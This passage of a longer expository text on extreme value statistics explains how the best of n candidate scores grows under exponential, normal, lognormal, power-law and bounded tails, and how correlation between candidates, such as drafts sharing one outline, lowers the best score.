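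Each doubling of the number of candidates also adds less than the one before. The exact averages in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* rise by 0.56 from one candidate to two, and by 0.24 from 100 to 200. Going from one million to two million raises the typical best by 0.14. In general, a doubling adds about 0.69/q(n).

### One growth equation for all of these tails

That rule for doublings is a special case. *Moderately Heavy Extreme Values under Extreme Long Range Dependence* (2025) uses a standard way of writing tails in the Gumbel domain. Apart from a factor that settles down to a constant, the tail at x is

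exp(−∫ du/h(u)),

where the integral runs from some fixed starting point up to x, and the slope of h goes to zero. For smooth scores, the function phi(x) = (1 − F(x))/f(x) from the hazard test can serve as h, and the formula is then exact. Setting the tail at q(n) equal to 1/n makes the integral equal to ln n plus a constant. Differentiating gives

dq/d(ln n) = phi(q).

So phi, which sets the size of the best score's random fluctuations, also sets how much the typical best score rises each time the number of candidates is multiplied by e. Solving the equation gives the leading growth of the best score for each tail.

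| Upper tail | phi(x) | Typical best score |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 1 | ln n |
| Normal | about 1/x | about √(2 ln n) |
| e^(−x^k) | x^(1−k)/k | (ln n)^(1/k) |
| Lognormal | about sigma² x/ln x | about exp(sigma √(2 ln n)) |

For a power-law tail, phi is proportional to x, and the best score grows like a power of n. For every tail in the table, phi eventually becomes negligible compared with x, so the best score grows more slowly.

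### Exponential scores

With exponential scores, doubling the number of candidates adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the best score, however large the search already is. The standard deviation of a single exponential score is 1, so raising the best score by one standard deviation always takes e times as many candidates, or about 2.7 times. With normal scores, going from 5 to 6 standard deviations requires 291 times as many.

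The exact average of the best is easy to find. Imagine the n scores in order from lowest to highest. The lowest of n exponential scores averages 1/n. Exponential scores have no memory: among candidates that exceed a given score, the excess has the same distribution as a fresh score. The gap from the lowest to the second lowest is therefore the lowest of n − 1 fresh scores, with average 1/(n − 1), and so on up to the last gap, with average 1. Adding these up gives

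1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

*Global fluctuations and Gumbel statistics* uses this decomposition to turn a problem about maxima into one about sums of independent variables, and notes that the decomposition seems to work only for exponential scores.

The sum is also the average number of records in n draws. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, each new record beats the old one by 1 on average, so the average best score equals the average number of records. Normal scores produce the same number of records on average, but the average improvement shrinks with each new record.

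The standard deviation of the best of n exponential scores levels off at 1.28, and the Gumbel law describes the best score's distribution almost perfectly. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (2019) finds that the law fails only when the best score is as low as about half of ln n. With a million candidates, that is a score of about 6.9, and a best score that low has a probability near e^(−1000).

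Over a small range of n, it is easy to mistake normal growth for exponential growth. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a straight line in ln n to the exact averages for 2 to 300 normal candidates:

0.659 + 0.396 ln n.

The line explains 98.9% of the variance, but extended to a million candidates it predicts an average of 6.13, while the true average is 4.86. A search with normally distributed scores would need more than a billion candidates to average 6.13. The errors of the fit already show the curvature that separates the two laws, because the line overshoots, undershoots and then overshoots again. Plotting those errors is therefore a better check than the percentage of variance explained.

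### Tails between and beyond

The family e^(−x^k) ranges from tails much lighter than the normal to tails nearly as heavy as a power law. Going from 100 candidates to a million triples ln n, which multiplies the typical best score by 3^(1/k). That is a factor of 1.7 for k = 2, 3 for k = 1, 9 for k = 1/2 and 243 for k = 1/5. Tails with k below 1 are heavy, and Majumdar and colleagues point out that for these the spread of the best score, a(n), widens as n grows. When k is above 1, a(n) shrinks, so the best score becomes more predictable.

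Real tails usually have another factor multiplying the exponential, and this factor can have a large effect at realistic n. For example, if a score is the sum of two independent exponential parts, its tail is (1 + x)e^(−x), and the typical best of a million is 16.7 instead of the 13.8 for e^(−x) alone.

The textbook method expands such factors in powers of 1/ln n, as in the normal derivation above. Zarfaty, Barkai and Kessler (2020) show in *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics* that the resulting formula can be inaccurate unless n is enormous. For symmetric densities proportional to e^(−C|x|^k) with unit standard deviation, the formula's error in q(n) falls to 10% of the fluctuation scale a(n) only at about 10^60 candidates for k = 1/2, 10^43 for k = 5 and 10^12,500 for k = 1/5.

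They fix this by keeping the approximate tail but solving the equation "tail equals 1/n" directly instead of expanding its solution. The answer involves the Lambert W function, the inverse of w e^w, which most mathematical software includes. The error then falls below 10% at about 2,800 candidates for k = 1/2 and about 36,000 for k = 5. The approximate tail was good enough, and nearly all of the error came from expanding in ln n and ln ln n, which don't differ much in size for any n that a search can reach.

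### Lognormal scores

A score is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, as tends to happen when a score is the product of many independent factors. Suppose the logarithm has standard deviation sigma, and measure the score in multiples of its median. Taking logarithms doesn't change which candidate wins, so the typical best lognormal score is exactly

q(n) = exp(sigma × the typical best normal score).

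Replacing the normal value by √(2 ln n) gives the usual growth law, exp(sigma √(2 ln n)), which grows faster than any power of ln n but slower than any positive power of n. Sigma has a large effect because it multiplies the exponent.

| Sigma | Typical best of 100 | Typical best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 116 |
| 2 | 105 | 13,450 |

With sigma = 0.25, a lognormal score is hard to tell from a normal one in a small sample, and the best of a million candidates scores only three times the median. With sigma = 2, the best of a million scores thousands of times the median. Both distributions are heavy-tailed, so knowing only that a distribution is heavy-tailed is little help in predicting the best score a search will find.

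The usual growth law is a much worse approximation for lognormal scores than for normal ones, because the error is in the exponent. For sigma = 1 and a million candidates, it gives 192, but the correct value is 116. Even at 10^100 candidates it is 20% too high. There is no reason to use it for calculation, since exponentiating a normal quantile from a table gives the exact value.

Percentage gains are the most natural way to compare lognormal growth with the alternatives. For lognormal scores with sigma = 1, doubling the number of candidates from 100 to 200 raises the typical best score by 28%, and doubling from one million to two million raises it by 15%. For exponential scores, the gains are 15% and 5%. A power law would give the same percentage both times. The lognormal percentage falls so slowly that it can look constant over a few doublings.

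### How far the winner is ahead

Multiplying n can also change how far the winner stands above the runner-up, but not when scores are exponential. Schehr and Majumdar (2013), in *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas*, show that the gap between place k and place k + 1 then has an exponential distribution with average exactly 1/k, regardless of n, so the winner leads the runner-up by 1 on average whether there are ten candidates or ten billion.

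The same pattern holds for the other distributions in the Gumbel domain when n is large and gaps are measured in units of a(n). For normal scores, that unit shrinks as n grows, and so does the winner's lead. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) proves that the lead multiplied by √(2 ln n) approaches a fixed distribution. The average lead is 0.54 standard deviations with ten normal candidates, 0.36 with 100, and about 0.20 with a million. In a large search of normal scores, the top few candidates are therefore close to tied, and a small scoring error can decide which of them wins.

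Francis Galton came across these gaps when he asked how a competition should divide its prize money between first and second place, and he arrived at a ratio of about three to one. If each prize is proportional to the competitor's lead over third place, average gaps of 1 and 1/2 put the winner 1.5 ahead and the runner-up 0.5 ahead, a ratio of exactly three to one. For normal scores the ratio is only approximate. Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, gives the winner's share as 71.9% with 10 competitors, 73.6% with 100 and 74.1% with 1,000, and the gap law implies that the share approaches 75% as the number of competitors grows.

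For lognormal scores, the winner's lead over the runner-up grows with n in absolute terms, because a(n) grows, but shrinks relative to the runner-up's score. With sigma = 1, the winner typically scores about 43% more than the runner-up among 100 candidates and about 22% more among a million.

### How slowly the normal limit sets in

The corrected formula for q(n) is accurate at modest n, but the Gumbel law for the fluctuations around q(n) is less so. Fisher and Tippett remarked in 1928 on the "extreme slowness" with which normal scores approach their limit.

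The reason is that phi is about 1/x for normal scores, so it changes within the range over which the best score varies. If phi were constant, as it is for exponential scores, the Gumbel law would be almost exact. A move of one unit of a(n) changes phi by a fraction of about 1/q(n)², or roughly 1/(2 ln n). That fraction is still 18% at 100 candidates and 4% at a million.

Peter Hall made this precise in 1979. Let b solve f(b)/b = 1/n, and let a = 1/b. His theorem, as stated by Gasull and colleagues, bounds the largest difference over all x between the exact probability F(ax + b)^n and the Gumbel value exp(−e^(−x)). For every n ≥ 2, this difference is less than 3/ln n and greater than a fixed positive constant divided by ln n. No other choice of shift and scale improves on the rate 1/ln n. Halving an error proportional to 1/ln n requires squaring the number of candidates.

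Hall's upper bound is loose. It exceeds 1 up to n = 20, so it gives no information there. The constants can be improved, though the rate cannot. Gasull and colleagues take b to be the exact q(n) and a = b/(1 + b²), and prove a bound of 1/ln n from n = 5 onwards. Their numerical comparison implies the following largest errors, in percentage points of probability.

| Shift and scale | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 10 billion |
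|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 15.4 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Fisher and Tippett | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Gasull and colleagues | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the better constants, the best score among 1,000 candidates follows the Gumbel law about as closely as the best among ten billion does with Hall's constants.

Many textbooks use neither. They take the explicit formula √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)) for the shift and 1/√(2 ln n) for the scale. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, worked out exactly what this costs. For large n the greatest error is

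(ln ln n)²/(16e ln n),

which is slower than Hall's rate by a factor of (ln ln n)². They found the corresponding rates for four other ways of measuring the distance between two distributions, including KL divergence, for which the error shrinks like (ln ln n)⁴/(512 (ln n)²). Even these formulas take a long time to become accurate. At a million candidates the expression above comes to 1.1 percentage points, while direct calculation gives 3.1.

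The penultimate approximation is more accurate because its shape parameter varies with n. Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019), in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, give a local value of about −1/(2 ln n) for normal scores, which explains the steady change in phi.

According to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020), shape estimates from finite samples tend to be closer to the local shape than to the limiting one, and the value being estimated changes as the batches get larger. A fit to the winners of many batches of 100 normal candidates should give a shape near −0.13, which would imply a ceiling about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Normal scores have no ceiling, and the best of 15 million candidates would typically reach that level.

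Another option is to change the scale of the scores. The square of a large normal score has a nearly exponential tail, so its phi is nearly constant. Hall showed in 1980 that the squared maximum, with suitable constants, converges at the rate 1/(ln n)². Zhu and Xiao, in *Improved Convergence Rates of Normal Extremes*, apply one more increasing transformation and reach a rate of 1/(ln n)³. Their curves are almost identical to the Gumbel law at n = 200.

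Zhu and Xiao also noticed that constants with a faster rate can be less accurate in the upper tail. Hall's 1979 constants did worse there than the textbook ones, even at n = 100,000. The rate describes the largest error anywhere, which for the textbook constants lies in the lower tail. The chance that a search beats a very high score depends on the upper tail, so a guarantee about the largest error may be the wrong guide for estimating it.

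### When to calculate exactly

All these approximations stand in for the exact formula, F(x)^n. If F is known and software can invert it, there is little reason to use anything else. To find the score that the best of n stays below with probability p, solve F(x)^n = p, or equivalently

1 − F(x) = 1 − p^(1/n) ≈ −ln(p)/n.

For a million normal candidates, the best score falls between 4.53 (p = 0.05) and 5.32 (p = 0.95) in 90% of searches. The Gumbel law with the textbook constants gives 4.56 and 5.33. An error of three percentage points in a probability can therefore correspond to an error of only a few hundredths of a standard deviation in the score. Such an error is harmless for most planning but may matter in a significance test.

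Working with the upper tail is better than computing p^(1/n) first. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 0.5^(1/n) to 1 once n passes about 10^16, and the answer loses digits well before that. Most statistical software lets you enter the tail probability directly.

For the average best score of normal candidates, DasGupta and colleagues recommend the score that a single candidate exceeds with probability 0.5615/n, where 0.5615 is e^(−0.5772). At n = 50 this gives 2.28 against an exact 2.25, and by n = 100 million the two agree to two decimals. If an explicit formula for q(n) is needed, Gasull and colleagues offer one that uses only logarithms. With L = ln(n²/2π),

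q(n)² ≈ L − ln L + (ln(2 ln n + 1/2) − 2)/L.

It gives 2.3263 for 100 candidates and 4.7534 for a million, both correct to four decimal places. The simple laws are still useful for seeing how the answer scales and for checking whether a computed number is plausible.

An exact calculation still gives the wrong answer if F is wrong. Suppose a grader adds up 100 independent exponential subscores. The total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and its distribution looks normal near the middle. If it were normal, the typical best of a million would be 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The true value is about 5.5, a score that a normal distribution would produce once in 50 million draws. The central limit theorem justifies the normal approximation near the centre, where most candidates are, but the best of a million depends on the upper tail, where the approximation is worst.

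## Power-law scores and scores with a maximum

For normal, exponential and lognormal scores, each doubling of the number of candidates eventually adds a smaller percentage to the best score than the doubling before it. For power-law scores the percentage stays the same. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which every candidate scores at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−alpha). Setting that probability equal to 1/n gives the typical best score:

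q(n) = n^(1/alpha).

The growth equation dq/d(ln n) = phi(q) gives the same answer. For a Pareto score, phi(x) is x/alpha, so multiplying the number of candidates by a given factor always raises the typical best score by the same percentage. With alpha = 3, the typical best of 1,000 candidates is 10 and the typical best of 1,000,000 is 100. Each doubling multiplies the typical best by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase, whether the search grows from 100 to 200 candidates or from one billion to two billion. Raising the typical best tenfold always takes 10^alpha times as many candidates, or 1,000 times as many in this example.

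| Tail index alpha | Typical best of 1,000 | Typical best of 1 million | Gain from each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 41% |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 26% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7% |

A power law doesn't necessarily produce very large scores. With alpha = 10, the typical best of a million is only four times the lowest possible score, while for a lognormal score with sigma = 0.5 it is nearly eleven times the median.

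Few real tails are exactly Pareto, but many approach c x^(−alpha) at high scores, for some constant c. The typical best is then close to (cn)^(1/alpha). Smith and Weissman work out how fast the error shrinks, which is usually like a power of n. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has alpha = 3 and c = 1.10. For 100 candidates, the formula gives 4.80 and the exact value is 4.54. For a million, both are 103.3.

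The distribution of the random variation around q(n) also approaches its limit quickly. When the best Pareto score is divided by n^(1/alpha), its distribution differs from the Fréchet law by at most about 0.27/n for large n, or about 0.03 percentage points at 1,000 candidates. The Gumbel approximation for normal scores is far less accurate at the same n.

### When the average best score is infinite

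A Pareto candidate at percentile u scores (1 − u)^(−1/alpha), and the winner's percentile has density n u^(n−1). The average best score is therefore

n ∫ u^(n−1) (1 − u)^(−1/alpha) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey of the subject, identifies this integral as a beta function, B(n, 1 − 1/alpha). For large n, B(n, b) is close to Gamma(b) n^(−b), where Gamma is the gamma function, the standard extension of the factorial to fractions. When alpha is greater than 1, this gives

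average best ≈ Gamma(1 − 1/alpha) n^(1/alpha).

For alpha = 3, the factor Gamma(2/3) is 1.354, so the best of a million candidates averages 135, compared with a typical best of 100 and a median of 113. The approximation is 1% too low for ten candidates and 0.1% too low for 100.

When alpha is 1 or less, the integral diverges at u = 1 and the average best score is infinite for every n. This also follows because the best of n is at least as high as the first candidate drawn, and the average score of a single candidate is already infinite. The survey gives n^(1/alpha) as the growth of the average best for every positive tail index, but for alpha of 1 or less that law holds only for the typical best and the median.

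Even when the average is infinite, any real batch of searches has a finite average. According to the survey, this average doesn't reliably predict the next batch's, because occasionally a single value far exceeds all the others. Much the same happens when the average is finite but alpha is only slightly above 1. With alpha = 1.1, the average best score is 10.5 times the typical best, and only about 7% of searches reach that average.

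The survey fits power laws to twelve real quantities. It reports the exponent of the density, which is one more than the tail index. Its estimates imply tail indices of 2.51 for copies sold of American bestsellers, 1.30 for the populations of US cities, 0.83 for the peak intensity of solar flares and 0.80 for the intensity of wars. Doubling the number of draws would therefore multiply the typical highest value by 1.3 for books, 1.7 for cities and 2.4 for wars. The fits deserve some caution because the survey describes some of them as unconfirmed and the book sales span little more than a factor of ten.

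The war data also can't follow a power law at every intensity. The survey measures intensity as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought, so no war can exceed 10,000. The most intense war in the data, between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, reached 382. The fitted curve has an infinite average, but the real average must be finite. The curve may still describe how the highest value grows within the range of the data.

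### The winner's lead does not fade

In a large search of normal scores, the top few candidates are nearly tied. Under a power law, the ratio of the best score to the second best has the same distribution at every n. The logarithm of a Pareto score is an exponential score with average 1/alpha, so the logarithm of this ratio is the gap between the best and second best of n exponential scores, and that gap has the same distribution however large n is.

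Barczy and Lovas (2026), in *Pick-up sticks problems for exponential and Pareto distributions*, prove that when scores are Pareto with index alpha, the runner-up's score as a fraction of the winner's falls below x with probability x^alpha. So the winner's score is more than r times the runner-up's with probability r^(−alpha), which means this ratio is also Pareto with index alpha. With alpha = 3, the winner's score is more than double the runner-up's in one search in eight and more than 26% higher in half of all searches, regardless of the number of candidates.

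Jordanova and Stehlík (2019), in *Logarithm of ratios of two order statistics and regularly varying tails*, give the average logarithm of the ratio between the scores at any two places in the ranking. For first and second place, it is 1/alpha, which corresponds to a lead of about 40% when alpha = 3. For first and tenth place, it is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9)/alpha, which for alpha = 3 corresponds to the winner scoring about 2.6 times as much as the tenth-place candidate.

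Barczy and Lovas studied whether sticks of random length can form a triangle. Three sticks can't if the longest is at least as long as the other two together. For three Pareto lengths with alpha = 1, the chance of this is 2(1 − ln 2), about 61%, and their formula gives 16% for alpha = 3. The distribution of the ratios between the top three scores doesn't depend on n, so these are also the chances that the best candidate in a larger search scores at least as much as the second and third combined.

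### One search says little about the next

For a power law, the unit of random variation, a(n), is q(n)/alpha, so it grows in proportion to the best score. With a million candidates and alpha = 3, the best score falls between 69 and 269 in 90% of searches, and its standard deviation is 92. The standard deviation is infinite when alpha is 2 or less.

If two people run equally large searches of the same source, the Fréchet law gives a probability of 2/(1 + r^alpha) that their best scores differ by a factor of at least r. For a factor of two, this is 22% with alpha = 3, 40% with alpha = 2 and 67% with alpha = 1. Such a gap can arise by chance, even if both people searched equally well. If a search of a million candidates with alpha = 3 happens to return a score of 200, an identical second search has only a 12% chance of doing as well. Running more searches shows how widely the individual results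 vary, but doesn't reduce that variation.

### A lognormal can stay ahead of a power law for a long time

A power law eventually overtakes every lognormal, because n^(1/alpha) grows faster than exp(sigma √(2 ln n)), but this can take a very large n. The table compares a lognormal score (sigma = 1, median 1) with a Pareto score (alpha = 3).

| Candidates | Typical best, lognormal | Typical best, Pareto | Gain from a doubling, lognormal | Gain from a doubling, Pareto |
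|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 10 | 22% | 26% |
| 1 million | 116 | 100 | 15% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 402 | 1,000 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 1,135 | 10,000 | 10% | 26% |

The typical best score grows faster for the lognormal than for the Pareto up to about 280 candidates, where it is 14.8 for the lognormal and 6.6 for the Pareto. Beyond that point the Pareto grows faster, but it doesn't catch up until about three million candidates, when both scores are about 144.

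The crossing point is sensitive to the scale and to alpha. If we rescale the Pareto score so that its median is also 1, it catches up at about 15 million candidates. If we leave the scale alone but change alpha from 3 to 4, it catches up at about three trillion. The limit law determines which score is eventually larger, but at any n that is practical for a search, the order depends on the constants and sigma, which the law does not include. Someone choosing between two sources for a search of 100,000 candidates needs to compare their values of q(100,000) rather than their tail classes.

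The point where the power law begins also matters. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, a guide to predicting maxima, uses human height as its example. Heights are close to normal only within two or three standard deviations of the mean, so a forecaster who assumes a normal distribution throughout will underestimate how extreme the tallest and shortest people are. The guide includes a simple tool that uses a normal distribution up to a chosen point and a Pareto tail above it.

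To see how much such a tail matters, we can attach one to a normal distribution at three standard deviations, a score that only one candidate in 741 exceeds. The density is continuous there if alpha is about 9.8. The best of 100 candidates is then typically 2.33, the same as for a normal score. The typical best of a million rises from 4.75 to 6.2, and the typical best of a billion roughly doubles, from 6.0 to 12.6, even though this power-law tail is fairly thin. A sample of 100 would contain almost no trace of the tail.

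### The gap to a maximum

A power-law score can also have a maximum. Suppose a Pareto score with alpha = 3 is cut off at 100. The typical best of 1,000 candidates is still 10.0, and for 100,000 candidates it is 45, compared with 46 without the cutoff. For a million it is 79 instead of 100, and for a billion it is 99.97 instead of 1,000. The cutoff has almost no effect until the typical best gets close to it, and after that the useful quantity to track is the remaining gap.

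Let M be the maximum, and suppose that a candidate lands within e of it with probability c e^beta when e is small. Setting this equal to 1/n gives the typical gap between the best score and the maximum:

M − q(n) ≈ (cn)^(−1/beta).

For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, c and beta are both 1, so the typical gap is 1/n. The average gap is exactly 1/(n + 1), because the winner's average percentile is n/(n + 1).

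The beta distribution covers a wider range of cases. Its density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1). The endpoint exponent is b, while a affects only the constant c. For example, with a = 2 and b = 3, a candidate lands within e of 1 with probability close to 4e³, and the gap is about (4n)^(−1/3). With a million candidates, the gap is about 0.0063, thousands of times the gap for uniform scores. At 100 candidates, the formula gives 0.136 and the exact value is 0.141.

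With a = 1 the gap is exactly n^(−1/beta), which makes comparison easy.

| Endpoint exponent beta | Gap at n = 100 | Gap at 1 million | Gap at 1 billion | Factor in n that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.0001 | 10^(−12) | 10^(−18) | 1.4 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.01 | 10^(−6) | 10^(−9) | 2 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 10^15 |

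When beta is below 1, candidates cluster near the maximum score, so a small search gets close to it. When beta is large, candidates become scarce well below the maximum.

If a candidate scores within e of the maximum with probability e^beta, the reciprocal of its gap to the maximum is a Pareto score with index beta, so the results for Pareto scores carry over. Every doubling of n cuts the winner's gap by the same percentage, and the runner-up is more than r times as far from the maximum as the winner with probability r^(−beta), at any n. For uniform scores, where beta is 1, the winner is less than half as far from the maximum as the runner-up in half of all searches. Once the gap is tiny, this rarely matters in absolute terms, because scores of 0.999999 and 0.9999995 are nearly the same.

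### Ceilings too far away to notice

A large beta can hide the ceiling completely. The gap n^(−1/beta) equals e^(−ln n/beta), which is close to 1 − ln n/beta as long as ln n is small compared with beta. For a score between 0 and 1, the typical best is then approximately

q(n) ≈ (ln n)/beta,

which is the growth law for exponential scores, and exponential scores have no maximum.

With beta = 50, the typical best score rises from 0 to 0.088 over the first 100 candidates. Multiplying the number of candidates by 100 three more times adds 0.080, then 0.073, then 0.067. Each gain is only 9% smaller than the previous one, and the last requires 100 million candidates. Reaching half of the maximum takes about 10^15 candidates, and reaching 90% takes 10^50. A searcher who saw only the best scores would have little reason to suspect a maximum, and knowing about it would hardly improve the forecast for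 any feasible search.

Large exponents arise when a score adds up many bounded parts, because the total is near its maximum only when every part is near its own maximum. If a grader marks a draft on 50 independent criteria, with each mark spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 50 and beta is also 50. The mean total is 25 with a standard deviation of 2.04, so the maximum is more than 12 standard deviations above the mean.

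The typical best of a million such drafts is 34.5, and the typical best of a billion is 36.8. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 34.7 and 37.2. The power law near the maximum is exact only within one point of it, and a draft lands there with probability 1/50!, or about once in 3 × 10^64 draws. So although the total belongs to the Weibull domain, the best total grows like the best of normal scores in any feasible search. With a single uniform mark, the maximum governs the result after a handful of draws.

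### Ceilings that the best score approaches even more slowly

Some scores with a maximum have no endpoint exponent. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (Fraga Alves and Neves, 2013) studies scores that have a finite maximum but a Gumbel limit. Fraga Alves and Neves point to athletics records, where analysts want to estimate the best possible performance and the estimated shape parameter is sometimes close to zero. For such scores, the gap to the maximum is a slowly varying function of n, so it eventually shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n.

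It's easy to construct an example. Let Y be an exponential score, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula X = Y/(1 + Y). The conversion preserves the ranking, so the same candidate wins. The typical best value of Y is ln n, and the distance from X to 1 is 1/(1 + Y), so

1 − q(n) = 1/(1 + ln n).

We can check the limit law with the hazard test. Here 1 − F(x) = exp(−x/(1 − x)), so phi(x) = (1 − x)². Its slope, −2(1 − x), goes to zero as x approaches 1, so X is in the Gumbel domain even though it has a maximum.

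The gap is 0.18 at 100 candidates, 0.067 at a million and 0.046 at a billion. Halving it requires roughly squaring the number of candidates. The lognormal running times discussed earlier also have a ceiling and a Gumbel limit, but their gap shrinks faster than 1/ln n, so the Gumbel class doesn't determine the rate here either.

The gap in this example is far more predictable than the gap for uniform scores. Fraga Alves and Neves show that random variation in the gap becomes negligible compared with the gap itself as n grows. With a million candidates, the gap falls between 0.056 and 0.073 in 90% of searches.

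A bounded score that approaches its maximum more slowly in the long run can still be closer to it at large n. Suppose two scores have a maximum of 1, and the expected gap between the best of n candidates and that maximum is n^(−1/10) for the first score and 1/(1 + ln n) for the second. The first gap eventually becomes smaller, but at a million candidates it is 0.25 while the second is 0.067, and it stays larger until n is nearly 10^16.

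## Correlated candidates, and bounds when the tail is unknown

The growth laws so far apply to independent candidates, but many searches produce candidates that resemble one another. Suppose a language model writes one outline and then turns it into 100 drafts. The drafts all share the outline's strengths and weaknesses, so they vary less among themselves than 100 independent drafts would. We can measure the resulting loss in the best score by the effective number of candidates, which is the number of independent candidates whose best score would be as high on average.

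### Equally correlated normal scores

The simplest case has normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in which every pair of candidates has the same correlation rho. We can build such scores by splitting each one into a shared part and a part of its own:

X_i = √rho × S + √(1 − rho) × Y_i,

where S and all the Y_i are independent standard normal numbers. In the example, S is the quality of the outline and Y_i is the luck of the ith draft. The two parts have variances rho and 1 − rho, which add up to 1. Two candidates have only S in common, so their correlation is rho.

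Since S is the same for every candidate, it has no effect on which one wins:

best X = √rho × S + √(1 − rho) × best Y.

S averages zero, so the average best score is √(1 − rho) times the average best of n independent normal scores. For a million candidates with rho = 0.5, it is 0.707 × 4.86 = 3.44 standard deviations, the same as for about 2,000 independent candidates.

| Correlation rho | Average best of 100 | Effective number | Average best of 1 million | Effective number |
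|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 | 4.86 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 70 | 4.61 | 290,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 | 3.44 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | under 3 | 1.54 | 10 |

The effective number grows roughly like n^(1 − rho), because √(1 − rho) × √(2 ln n) equals √(2 ln n^(1 − rho)). This rule gives 1,000 for the worked case, half the correct figure, but it shows why the loss grows with the search. With rho = 0.5, matching the average best of a million independent candidates takes about 190 billion correlated ones.

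The shared part also makes the best score less predictable. The best of a million independent normal scores has a standard deviation of about 0.25. With rho = 0.5 it is 0.73. Nearly all of that comes from S, whose contribution doesn't shrink as more candidates are drawn.

All this applies when every draft shares one outline. If the model instead writes 1,000 outlines and 1,000 drafts of each, drafts of the same outline still have a correlation of 0.5, but the search can select a good outline as well as a good draft. The median best score is about 4.7, compared with 4.8 for a million independent drafts and 3.4 for a million drafts of one outline. So the average similarity between candidates matters less than whether they all share one outline.

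Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive the mean and variance of the score at each rank from the independent case. Their result includes negative correlations, which make √(1 − rho) greater than 1 and raise the best score. The improvement is tiny in a large search, because n candidates can't all have a correlation below −1/(n − 1) with one another. With 100 candidates, it is at most 0.5%. Schneider's *pMaxCorrNor* provides an R function that computes the chance that the best score exceeds any given cutoff.

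### When only nearby candidates are alike

In other searches each candidate resembles its neighbours but not those far away. For example, a program might produce a long chain of drafts by randomly editing the previous one each time, without looking at the scores. Suppose every draft has the same score distribution F and the dependence between two drafts depends only on how far apart they are in the chain.

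For many such sequences, the chance that none of n candidates exceeds a high score x is close to

F(x)^(theta n),

where theta is a number between 0 and 1 that statisticians call the extremal index. The precise definition uses a threshold that rises with n so that the expected number of candidates above it tends to some constant tau. With independent candidates, the chance that none exceeds the threshold tends to e^(−tau). If it tends to e^(−theta tau) for every tau, then theta is the extremal index. The best score therefore grows like the best of theta × n independent candidates, as Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, puts it.

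*Extremal Theory for Stochastic Processes* (Leadbetter and Rootzén, 1987) gives a simple example in which each candidate's score is the larger of two neighbours, Z_i and Z_(i+1), in a sequence of independent numbers. The best of n candidates is then the largest of n + 1 numbers, whereas the best of n independent candidates with the same score distribution would be the largest of 2n, so theta is 1/2. If each score is the largest of three neighbours, theta is 1/3.

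High scores in this example come in pairs, because each high Z lifts two candidates. In general, 1/theta is the average size of a cluster of high scores. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) describes a practical way to estimate theta from these clusters. Two scores above a chosen high threshold belong to the same cluster if they are fewer than r places apart, and theta is roughly the number of clusters divided by the number of scores above the threshold. If 60 scores exceed the threshold in 20 clusters, the estimate is 1/3. The estimate depends somewhat on the threshold and on r.

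Leadbetter and Rootzén also show why theta can't exceed 1. The chance that at least one candidate beats the threshold is at most the sum of the individual chances, which tends to tau. So e^(−theta tau) must be at least 1 − tau for every tau, and for small tau this fails if theta is above 1.

A positive theta leaves the type of limit law unchanged, so the tests for the three domains still apply to F. Clustering does change the winner's lead, because the runner-up may come from the same cluster. In the example with pairs, the top two scores are usually identical.

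Correlation lowers the best score by as much as shrinking a search of independent candidates from n to theta × n. For normal scores with theta = 1/2, the drop is only 0.14 standard deviations at a million candidates. For power-law scores, the best score is multiplied by theta^(1/alpha) at every n, a 29% drop when theta = 1/2 and alpha = 2. For scores with an endpoint exponent beta, the gap to the maximum is multiplied by theta^(−1/beta), so it doubles for uniform scores when theta = 1/2.

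### Berman's condition for normal scores

For normal sequences, theta is usually 1. Let r_k be the correlation between candidates k places apart. Berman's condition is that

r_k × ln k → 0 as k → ∞.

Leadbetter and Rootzén report that under this condition the best of n correlated normal scores has the same limit law as the best of n independent ones, with the same shift and scale. Correlations that fall like 0.9^k or 1/k satisfy the condition easily, but those that fall like 1/ln k just fail it.

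The split into shared and own parts explains the logarithm. If distant candidates have a small correlation r, they behave roughly as if they had a shared part with standard deviation √r. The best score's own random variation is about 1/√(2 ln n), so the shared part is negligible by comparison only if r × ln n is close to zero. The reduction in the average best, from √(2 ln n) to √(1 − r) × √(2 ln n), is negligible under the same condition.

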